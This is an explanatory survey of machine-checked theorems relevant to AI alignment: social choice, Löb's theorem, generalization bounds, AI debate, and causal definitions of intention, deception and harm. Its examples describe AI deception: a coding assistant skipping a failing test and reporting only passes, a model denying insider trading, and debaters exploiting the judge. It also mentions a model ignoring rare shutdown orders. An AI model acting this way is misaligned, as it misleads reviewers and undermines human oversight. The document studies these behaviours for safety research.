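An AI that acts for many people needs a way to combine their preferences. Majority voting on each pair of options doesn't always give a ranking. If three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a few basic fairness conditions.

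Let there be finitely many voters and at least three alternatives. A profile P gives each voter i a ranking of the alternatives. A social welfare function F turns every possible profile into a single group ranking, F(P). Arrow's theorem uses three definitions:

- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks a above b in P, then F(P) ranks a above b.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if every voter ranks a against b the same way in P and P′, then F(P) and F(P′) rank a against b the same way.
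- **Dictator:** a voter d such that, for every profile P and all alternatives a and b, if d ranks a above b, then so does F(P).

The theorem is that every F with unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives has a dictator. (This independence condition is different from the one for lotteries.)

Nipkow, in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, checked two proofs by the economist John Geanakoplos in Isabelle. One of them goes as follows:

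1. Suppose every voter puts some alternative b either first or last. Then the group also puts b first or last. If it didn't, there would be alternatives a and c with a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. Let every voter move c above a. Since b stays at one end of each ranking, nobody's ranking of b against a or c changes, so the group still has a at least as high as c. But unanimity now requires c above a, which is a contradiction.
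2. Start with b last for everyone, and move it to first place for one voter at a time. The group puts b last at the start and first at the end, so by step 1 it must jump from last to first when some particular voter switches. Call that voter d.
3. Take any profile in which d ranks a above c, where neither is b. Move b to first place for the voters who switched before d, to last place for those who switch after d, and between a and c for d. Everyone now ranks a against b as they did just before d switched, when b was last for the group, so the group puts a above b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after d switched, so the group puts b above c. Therefore the group puts a above c. Moving b can't have affected this, so d decides every pair that doesn't include b.
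4. For a pair a and b, repeat the argument with c in the role of b. This gives a voter who decides between a and b. That voter must be d, because d's switch in step 2 reversed the group's ranking of a and b while nobody else changed anything.

One of the Isabelle versions in Nipkow's *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2026 edition) represents each voter's preferences by a function from alternatives to real numbers. Independence of irrelevant alternatives lets the group ranking of a and b depend only on how each voter orders them, not on the size of the numbers. If the size could matter, adding up everyone's numbers for each alternative would satisfy independence and unanimity without a dictator, and Arrow's theorem would be false. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the many proposals for combining people's preferences that use strength of preference.

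These proofs are short. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) lists Nipkow's at 350 and 300 lines. Wiedijk's version, described in *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*, uses an older proof assistant called Mizar and is longer. Nipkow attributes the difference to Isabelle's better automation. Testing would not be a substitute for a proof even in the smallest case, because two voters and three alternatives allow 6³⁶ (about 10²⁸) social welfare functions.

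### Errors in published proofs

Julian Blau found a mistake in Arrow's original proof without a proof assistant. His paper appeared in 1957, six years after Arrow's book. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) recounts this discovery and how Arrow then adjusted the theorem's conditions and simplified the proof. This history is one reason researchers later wanted to check the theorem by machine.

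Formalizers found problems in the later literature. Nipkow discusses gaps in published work, and Wiedijk lists "proof errors" among his paper's keywords. Both completed their proofs, so the theorem itself held up. In a mature field, one hopes that formalization will expose careless steps but rarely overturn a result that many people have studied. It's less clear that alignment theorems would hold up as well, because far fewer people have read them.

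Nipkow also derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voting rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick a single winner. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking. If at least three alternatives can win, every strategy-proof rule always picks one particular voter's favorite among them. So if an AI asks people for their rankings and chooses among three or more possible winners by a rule that doesn't always follow one person, someone will sometimes have a reason to lie.

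Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) moved this work to Lean in *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*. Earlier projects had mostly checked impossibility theorems, which show that no voting method has every desirable property. They also proved properties of a specific voting method, which is closer to what an engineer needs, since someone choosing a method wants to know which properties it has.

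In voting theory, researchers have also checked a proof that a machine wrote. They translated a voting problem into a large logical formula, had a program search for a contradiction, and extracted a proof that compares 21 profiles. The argument was still hard for people to follow after the researchers simplified it, so they checked it in Isabelle.

### Löb's theorem and agents that read each other's code

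Some work on AI agents concerns what they can prove about each other or about themselves. Let T be a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. Since T is consistent, it therefore can't prove □P → P for every statement P, even though this only means that T's proofs can be trusted.

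The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. There is a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P).

1. T can reason about its own proofs, so from S → (□S → P) it derives □S → (□□S → □P).
2. T also proves □S → □□S, because a proof can be checked, and the check can be written out as another proof. Therefore T proves □S → □P.
3. By assumption T proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P.
4. That is the right-hand side of the definition of S, so T proves S. Since it has a proof of S, T also proves □S, and therefore P.

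If P is a contradiction, then □P → P means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem also has a more encouraging application, to cooperation between programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two FairBots play, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, so it may seem that neither search could ever succeed.

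In fact they cooperate. Let A mean that one program cooperates and B that the other does. By construction, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. If T proves that both cooperate, it proves A and it proves B, so each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates. T can follow this argument, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, T proves that both cooperate. The programs don't need to have identical code, and FairBot can't be exploited. As long as T proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. (A real program can search only proofs up to some length, so a practical version needs a form of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof lengths.)

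Löb's theorem limits how an AI can approve a successor. Suppose both reason in T, and the successor will act only when it has proved that an action is safe. To approve the successor's actions in general, the AI would have to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. This has the form □P → P, which T proves only when it already proves P, so the AI would have to verify each action itself in advance. It could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, but each generation would then be weaker than the last. A person who uses a proof assistant doesn't face this obstacle, because they can assume that its axioms are sound.

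Much of the logic behind these arguments exists in Lean. The summary of *Foundation*, a library of mathematical logic, lists Gödel's first and second incompleteness theorems and provability logic, which studies the symbol □. It doesn't list Löb's theorem by name, though the theorem is the central axiom of the standard provability logic. Checking the FairBot argument would also require defining the programs and the game, and proving that the programs satisfy A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

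The library's list doesn't include logical induction or updateless decision theory. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. This definition is exact enough to formalize, though doing so would take a lot of work. Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. Applying it requires specifying what would happen if a program gave a different output from the one it does give. That has no agreed definition, so there is not yet a settled statement for a proof assistant to check.

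### Does a trained model satisfy the axioms?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has the form "if the axioms hold, there is a utility function". Isabelle has checked a proof of this conditional, but that is not evidence that any particular language model satisfies the axioms.

People often violate the independence axiom. Li mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people take a certain $1 million over a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. A model trained on human writing might make the same choices, but this would need testing.

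As with exploits, one pair of answers like these can show that a model violates the axioms, but no number of tests can prove that it satisfies them. Inferring the rest of a model's choices from a sample would require something like a generalization bound from learning theory, which allows for some errors. The model also may not have a single preference relation to test. If its choice depends on which option comes first in the prompt, it isn't clear what "the model prefers p to q" means.

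The choice of outcomes also matters. If an outcome can be the complete history of what a model does, then any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the history the model produces and 0 to all others. The theorem is informative about a model only if outcomes are defined more coarsely. Even then, it doesn't identify the utility function, so an AI whose goal is to hurt people can satisfy every axiom.

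Impossibility theorems are somewhat easier to apply, because they cover every procedure of a certain type. Developers often train one reward model on comparisons from many people, and the scores it gives to responses amount to a group ranking. If training were a fixed function from people's complete rankings to the group ranking, Arrow's theorem would show that no design could combine unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the absence of a dictator. However, real training uses only some of the possible comparisons, and its results depend partly on chance. Applying the theorem to a deployed system therefore requires first showing that the system fits the definition of a social welfare function.

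## Machine-checked learning theory and debate

A test measures how a model performs on the test cases. Concluding anything about new cases requires a theorem that relates performance on the two sets of cases. Learning theory has many such theorems, called generalization bounds, and several now have machine-checked proofs.

### What a generalization bound says

Suppose we draw n examples x₁, …, xₙ independently from one source, μ. Each candidate model i has a loss fᵢ(x), which measures how badly it does on example x. In training we see a model's average loss on the n examples, but we care about its expected loss, E[fᵢ(x)], on a new example from μ.

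For one model chosen in advance, the two numbers are close when n is large. But training chooses the model after seeing the examples, and if there are enough candidates, some of them will do well by luck. A bound therefore has to cover the worst gap among all the candidates, called the uniform deviation:

UD = supᵢ | (1/n) Σₖ fᵢ(xₖ) − E[fᵢ(x)] |

Here sup is the largest value, or the limit of the largest values if there is no single largest one.

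Rademacher complexity measures how much room a set of models has for luck. Flip a fair coin for each example and write σₖ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model whose losses line up best with the coins:

Rₙ = E[ supᵢ | (1/n) Σₖ σₖ fᵢ(xₖ) | ]

The expectation is over the examples and the coin flips. Since the flips are pure noise, a set of models that can match them can match almost anything.

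Suppose every loss is between −b and b, and let δ be the chance of an unlucky sample that one is willing to accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

UD ≤ 2Rₙ + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) checks the standard proof. The proof first replaces the expected loss with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample makes no statistical difference, so each swap can be decided by a coin flip. The σₖ represent these coin flips, and the argument shows that UD is at most 2Rₙ on average. Changing a single example moves UD by at most 2b/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, UD exceeds its average by ε or more with probability at most exp(−ε²n/2b²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the second term.

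### The formal proofs

The first machine-checked generalization bounds covered simpler cases. Bagnall and Stewart's MLCert (2019), written in Rocq, covers any finite set of models. For N models, around (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to keep the gap between training error and true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They applied it to small neural networks.

In 2021, Tassarotti and colleagues used an older version of Lean to prove that decision stumps are PAC learnable. A decision stump is a rule with a single cutoff, such as "flag any temperature above 38". PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the learner, given enough examples, will probably find a cutoff that is approximately right. This is a textbook exercise, but Tassarotti and colleagues also had to prove that the learner's choice is measurable, meaning that one can assign probabilities to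 it. Textbooks often assume this without proof.

Sonoda and colleagues met the same problem on a larger scale. A model with real-number weights belongs to an uncountable set, and the largest gap over such a set may not have a well-defined probability. They first proved the bound for countable sets, then extended it to models whose losses vary continuously with the weights. For those models, it's enough to check a countable set of weights that comes arbitrarily close to every other, as fractions do for the real numbers. The textbook result held, and the formalization produced an exact list of conditions that they couldn't find stated together in any textbook. The work took more than two years, mostly by hand. From mid-2025 they used AI for routine steps such as converting between types of number, but it couldn't reliably write whole proofs.

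*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) relied much more on AI. It formalized a set of sharper and more difficult bounds in about 30,000 lines of Lean, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. This took about 500 hours of supervising Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. The AI completed about 15% of the definitions and theorems alone, another 30% from a sketch, and 40% from a full proof in ordinary language. A person had to step in for the remaining 15%. Zhang, Lee and Liu describe the library as built from scratch, although Sonoda and colleagues note that it started with a small amount of existing Lean code, including some of their own.

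Zhang and colleagues also found that textbook statements of Dudley's theorem, which bounds the expected maximum of a random process, often leave out conditions or the value of the constant. The Lean version lists every condition and gives the constant as 12√2.

Zhang and colleagues say the most dangerous failure was a successful proof of a false statement, but in the three cases they describe, the AI never finished a proof. Its own reviews had passed the statements several times, and it kept leaving `sorry` in place of a proof and proposing larger rewrites until a person found a counterexample. One of the statements used a rectangle's area as an upper bound on the area under a curve that could rise above the rectangle. Lean doesn't accept proofs of false statements, so these mistakes showed up as proofs that nobody could complete. A true statement that is weaker than it looks wouldn't be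 caught this way, because Lean would accept its proof.

Their theorem about linear regression seems to have this problem. Let σ be the amount of noise, r the number of independent directions in the data, and n the number of data points. The theorem is meant to show that the squared prediction error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), for positive constants C₁ and C₂. This bound is useful because it halves when the amount of data doubles, but that is only true if the constants stay the same as n grows. The printed Lean statement introduces C₁ and C₂ last, after n, the data and the estimator, so they can depend on all three.

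For any given n, one can choose C₁ large enough that the error stays within the limit at least half the time, and C₂ small enough that 1 − exp(−C₂r) is below one half. The conclusion then holds for any estimator, even one that ignores the data. The proof may well provide fixed constants. If so, moving "there exist C₁ and C₂" to the front of the statement would fix the problem.

### A spam filter and a large network

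Suppose a spam filter represents each email as a list of numbers x and has a list of weights w, both with Euclidean length at most 1. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score s between −1 and 1. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for other email, and let the loss be (1 − ys)/2. The loss then ranges from 0 for a fully confident right answer to 1 for a fully confident wrong one.

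The constant ½ in the loss cancels out of UD, which leaves a linear function of the weights with b = ½. Sonoda and colleagues proved in Lean that linear functions have complexity at most XW/√n, where X and W are the maximum lengths of the inputs and the weights. The input here is yx/2, so X = ½ and W = 1. With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.01,

UD ≤ 2 × 0.005 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 100 / 10,000) ≈ 0.025

If the filter's average loss on these emails is 0.10, its expected loss on new emails from the same source is at most about 0.125, unless the sample was one of the unluckiest 1%. This bound holds whichever weights the training chose.

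The same theorem gives no useful bound for a large neural network. Ordinary image classifiers have learned to fit completely random labels, so assume that a network can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the n examples. If a wrong answer scores ½ and a right answer scores −½, then for any sequence of coin flips, some setting of the weights matches the flips exactly. Rₙ is therefore ½ and the bound on UD is more than 1, but two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

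Counting the possible models doesn't give a useful bound for large networks. MLCert's theorem covers every network on a real computer, because stored weights can take only finitely many values. But a network with 10 billion 16-bit weights has 2^(160 billion) possible settings. Given a million labeled examples and the usual constants, the theorem limits the generalization gap to about 235, even though the gap can't exceed 1.

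Large networks still often do well on new examples. These bounds can't explain why, because they cover every setting of the weights, including ones training would never find. A proof about a particular network can avoid this problem but needs other methods.

The sampling assumption is a further obstacle, and it's easy to miss in the Lean code. Sonoda and colleagues build independence into how they construct the sample, so their main theorem has no hypothesis called "independence". The expected loss uses the same distribution μ as the sample, so the theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples.

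Deployment breaks both assumptions. Spammers rewrite their emails until the filter lets them through. An AI agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its inputs depend on each other and may look nothing like its training data.

Even when the assumptions hold, a model can have a small average loss and still disobey rare shutdown orders, as with the corrigible agents. If one conversation in 100,000 contains such an order, a sample of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing none.

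### Debate

A generalization bound also assumes that somebody can tell which outputs are wrong. Debate is a proposal for cases where people can't. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that the judge can recognize a flaw once an opponent points it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 and showed that with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. However, this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

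Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, remove this assumption for honest debaters. They consider a procedure M with T steps, some of which call for human judgment. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, where someone has to decide whether each study has a clear flaw. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. Its answers can be random. For example, if three quarters of people would say that a study is flawed, the oracle answers yes with probability ¾.

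In Irving's Lean version, the debaters are called Alice and Bob and the verifier is called Vera. Alice claims that M's answer is yes, and Bob disputes it. The debate goes through M one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next step gives a 1, given the results so far.
2. If Bob accepts p, a coin that lands heads with probability p decides the result, and they go on to the next step.
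3. If Bob objects, Vera puts that one question to the oracle many times. Alice wins if p is close to the fraction of yes answers, and otherwise Bob wins.
4. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, published the code for a single step. With some variables renamed, it is:

```lean
def step (alice : Alice) (bob : Bob) (vera : Vera)
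    (soFar : Vector Bool n) : Comp AllIds (State (n+1)) := do
  let claim ← (alice _ soFar).allow_all
  if (← (bob _ soFar claim).allow_all) then do
    let bit ← bernoulli claim
    return .ok (soFar.cons bit)
  else
    return .error (← (vera _ soFar claim).allow_all)
```

`Comp` is the type of computations that can flip coins and query oracles but can't inspect the oracles' internals, which lets Irving count how many queries each player makes. `bernoulli claim` flips the coin, and `soFar.cons bit` adds the result to the record. `.error` ends the debate with Vera's verdict and doesn't indicate a failure, despite its name.

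### The stability assumption and the theorem

Alice can misstate each probability by an amount too small for Vera to notice, and these errors can add up over many steps. Suppose M makes 1,000 oracle queries and outputs yes only if every reply is yes. If the oracle always returns yes, M outputs yes. But if the probability of each yes drops to 99.9%, M outputs yes only 37% of the time.

The theorem therefore requires M to be stable. M is K-Lipschitz if changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most ε changes the probability that M outputs yes by at most Kε. In the example above, K is about 1,000. If M instead picked one of the 1,000 questions at random and output the oracle's answer, K would be 1.

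Let l be the length of a question to the oracle. For a K-Lipschitz procedure that says yes with probability above ⅔ when the true answer is yes, and below ⅓ when it is no, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following:

- If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does.
- If the true answer is no, an honest Bob wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Alice does.
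- The honest players need time O(K²T log T). Vera needs time O(K² + l log T) and asks the oracle O(K²) questions.

O(K²) means at most some fixed number times K². The number of questions for Vera doesn't depend on T, so a longer procedure doesn't require more human judgment if K stays the same. The dishonest player can have unlimited computing power.

In the proof, an honest Alice states nearly correct probabilities, so she almost always survives an objection. An honest Bob objects to any probability that is far enough off for Vera to detect. Any remaining lies are around 1/(150K) or smaller, and stability limits their combined effect to about 1/150, which is too small to raise ⅓ above 2/5.

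The paper gives the second guarantee as "soundness 2/5", meaning that a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. Irving's summary of the Lean version listed 3/5 for both guarantees. He explained that these were probabilities of success and only had to be above ½. Repetition can raise them, so the majority result of 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time.

The constant factor in O(K²) is large. With the paper's constants and K = 1, Vera queries the oracle about 20 million times. Such constants are often much larger than necessary, but this protocol checks a probability near ½ to within 1/600, which takes hundreds of thousands of answers regardless. The Lean proof uses different constants, which are the ones to trust according to the paper. Debate also saves Vera work only when K is well below √T, and it's unclear how anyone would establish K for a plan written in English.

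The Lean proof covers somewhat less than the paper. It counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out memory, according to the project's summary page on Reservoir, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. It also uses a slightly different definition of stability, which makes the theorem a little stronger. In the paper, Alice and Bob generate the coin flips together so that neither can rig them, while in Lean the protocol supplies the randomness. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step", and did the formalization mainly to learn Lean 4.

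### Would trained debaters play honestly?

The theorem shows that honest strategies exist and win, but not that training would find them. This matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run debates without human judgment and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Alice is wrong and Bob has learned to stay silent, her answer would be accepted, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

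*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can go wrong even with a perfect judge. In its simplest example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. A Proposer gives an answer along with one of two arguments, and a Responder replies "yes" or "no". If the Proposer uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the true answer, whatever the reply. Otherwise, the judge repeats the reply. The debaters know these rules but not which argument is decisive or which answer is true, and they see only the judge's verdicts.

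Suppose each debater tries to minimize the number of rounds it loses in the worst case. In the Responder's worst case, the Proposer always has the true answer and the decisive argument, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does. All its strategies are therefore equally good by this measure, including always agreeing with the Proposer. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder always agrees, the judge approves and the Proposer has no reason to change, so the debaters are wrong in every round.

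Lechner and colleagues suggest minimizing regret instead. The Responder's regret is the number of lost rounds it could have won with a different reply. A Responder that always disagrees has no regret, and the debaters then make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. In another example, though, debaters who minimize regret can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

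*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) studies how debaters could minimize regret when there are too many possible arguments to list. Lechner and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the answer the debaters settle on is correct, and that it doesn't require them to learn how the judge decides.

A fallible judge makes learning harder. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the judge is wrong in k rounds, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each guess, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels, but this need not happen in debate.

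Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that would take an honest debater exponentially long to find. The 2023 theorem avoids it by covering only procedures that a person could have checked by reading the whole record. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a protocol in which one AI breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, so nobody has to locate the flaw. This protocol also needs a stability assumption. One way to meet it is to have several independent pieces of evidence for each smaller claim. But the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, which no specialist had checked, stresses that the protocol can't verify this independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list that as an open problem.

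Other recent theory concerns how much effort oversight takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyzes how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) covers protocols with only one prover and an oracle, a black box that the computation can consult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used two competing debaters because the best-known theorems about a single prover fail when there is an oracle.

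Irving hoped to reuse the Lean definitions for follow-up results, but none of these later debate theorems appear to have machine-checked proofs, including those on prover-estimator debate, regret and single provers. Lechner and colleagues wrote and verified their proofs themselves, after using ChatGPT and Claude to brainstorm some of the ideas.

Experiments give some evidence about how real models behave. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates about code and logic and found that debate beat simpler methods only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports experiments that imitate training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Accuracy rose, but in some cases the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debates with more rounds were more resistant to this.

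## Attempts to define intention, deception and harm

The theorems about learning and debate count mistakes, such as a wrong label or an answer that differs from a fixed procedure's. Many alignment claims are about an AI's intentions, or about whether it deceived or harmed someone, which are harder to define. All three depend partly on what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. Several of the most exact definitions therefore use structural causal models, which describe how some facts depend on others.

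### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that give their values. For example, let S be 1 if a switch is on, and let L be 1 if a lamp is lit. Something outside the model determines S, and the model's only equation is L = S.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. If we set S to 0, the lamp goes out, because L still follows its equation. If we set L to 0, perhaps by unscrewing the bulb, the switch stays on. Observation alone wouldn't reveal this difference, because without an intervention the switch and the lamp are always both on or both off.

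A computer can also use the model to answer "what if" questions exactly. To find out whether the lamp would have been dark with the switch off, it changes S and recalculates L.

### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by asking whether an agent would still have acted if its action had made no difference to the outcome. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose it chooses action a, and imagine that the variables in a set O were going to take the values that a gives them, whatever the agent did. The agent intends to affect the variables in O if:

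1. some alternative action would then be at least as good as a, and
2. this isn't true of any smaller part of O.

The definition uses sets because an agent can have several aims. Someone who plants a bomb to kill two people might still plant it if one of them were certain to die anyway. The agent intends a particular outcome for a variable if it intends to affect that variable and the outcome is the best one it considers possible.

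The trolley problem is an easy case. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it to a side track where it will kill one man. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would score 0, so the bystander would not pull the lever. The bystander therefore intends to save the five. If the man were going to die anyway, doing nothing would score −6 and the bystander would still pull the lever, so the man's death is a side effect. This matches most people's judgment.

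In a harder version, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man. In a model with a single variable for the man's death, his death stops the trolley. If he were certain to die, the trolley would stop without anyone pulling the lever, so a bystander who pulls it intends to kill him. In a model with separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, only the hit stops the trolley, so the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him.

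Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They think a single variable for hitting and killing the man is right for a bystander who can't imagine one without the other. This is a sensible philosophical reply, but it's a problem for anyone relying on a theorem, because a developer could make "this system never intends to kill" true by splitting one variable into two.

Another of their examples is a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades and the job equally, but by the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. She would stop studying if the grades were guaranteed, because the job follows from them, but not if only the job were guaranteed. The definition gives the right answer if one adds a variable for her sense of accomplishment and attaches the value of the grades to that instead.

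The rule about the best possible outcome is also a problem because it implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" would be a better word. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) identifies two general faults: an agent can "intend" outcomes that it can't influence, and can fail to intend the outcomes that were its reason for acting. For example, a student who studies mainly to pass would intend only the top mark. The paper proposes a replacement definition, in which an agent intends the specific outcomes that give it its reason to choose one policy over another, and includes a proof that this definition avoids the first fault.

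### Deception

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt proposed a definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. This definition makes no claim about what goes on in the agent's mind.

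Sahbane and colleagues test the definition on a bluff. A signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and knows whether it is. It either defends or retreats, and a target who sees only this move decides whether to attack. The signaler gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target wants to attack only a weak signaler.

The signaler's best policy is always to defend, and the target's is to attack only if the signaler retreats. A weak signaler that defends is bluffing, and it meets all three conditions. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaler would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2, so it defends to prevent an attack. The target acts as if the signaler were strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaler was weak. The signaler doesn't believe that it is strong.

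However, the signaler lacks this belief for an odd reason. It defends whether it's strong or weak, so its behavior doesn't depend on its strength. By the definition, it doesn't believe that it's weak either, although it has just observed that it is. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts the definition, treats such beliefs as impossible to identify from behavior.

The definition handles true but misleading statements well. Suppose a coding assistant wants a reviewer to approve its program. It skips the one test that would fail and reports, truthfully, that every test it ran has passed. The reviewer wrongly believes the program works and approves it, so the assistant has deceived the reviewer without lying. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes a computer-game character built to mislead other AI agents. The character used misdirection rather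 than false statements in 95.8% of its deceptions, so fact-checking would have missed nearly all of them.

The three conditions don't require the agent to have caused the false belief. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that a coffee brand is local and wouldn't buy it otherwise. A sales assistant who knows the truth offers a discount, and the customer buys the coffee. The assistant intentionally caused the purchase, the customer has a false belief, and the assistant doesn't share it. The conditions therefore count this as deception, though many people would say that the assistant only took advantage of a mistake.

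Other researchers leave intention out of their definitions of deception. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does so because the field hasn't settled whether language models have intentions. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, so a signal is deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaler's favor.

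*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. With fair coins, it trades and denies doing so a quarter of the time. Biased coins could make this the most common outcome, but nothing in the system would select the denial because of its effect on anyone. A definition of deception that requires intention therefore excludes the system with biased coins, while one based on effects would probably include it.

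Each definition has its uses. A regulator might care only about effects, because the denial misleads the person who hears it either way. But unlike a coin, an agent that denies the trade to keep its profits may find another way to mislead people if someone blocks the first.

Applying a definition based on belief to a language model requires knowing what the model believes. The obvious way to find out is to change what the model observes and see whether its behavior changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a new description of the situation might change the model's beliefs, start it role-playing, or give it a reason to mislead, and that these effects are hard to tell apart.

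Asking the model isn't reliable either. Shkolnikov imagines telling a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE", then asking it to reveal the number. If the game is repeated many times with no randomness until the last answer, the model is in the same state each time it is asked, yet it may reveal different numbers, so it can't have chosen a different number in each run beforehand.

Shkolnikov suggests a better test for the trading case, which compares how strongly the model favors denying a trade it made with how strongly it favors admitting a trade it didn't make. Both statements are false, but only the denial protects its profits. If the model favors only the denial, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading people affects what it says. He reports that in experiments on two families of open models, some behavior that looked deceptive had no such mechanism behind it, but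 what the recipient knew could affect the model's preference for deceiving.

### Harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add two things to a causal model: a utility for each outcome, and a default utility d, which represents what the person could reasonably expect. An action x harms someone if:

- **H1:** the utility of the actual outcome is below d, and
- **H2:** doing x rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

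To test H2, one switches to the alternative action, optionally holding other variables at their actual values, and checks whether the better outcome follows.

This last rule deals with harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But the cannonball didn't kill him, because he was already dead. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The same reasoning applies to a drone that bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

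The default, d, separates harming someone from failing to help them. A diner who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than if they had tipped. Beckers and colleagues think that this harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in European countries where they don't. The two cases have the same equations and utilities and differ only in d.

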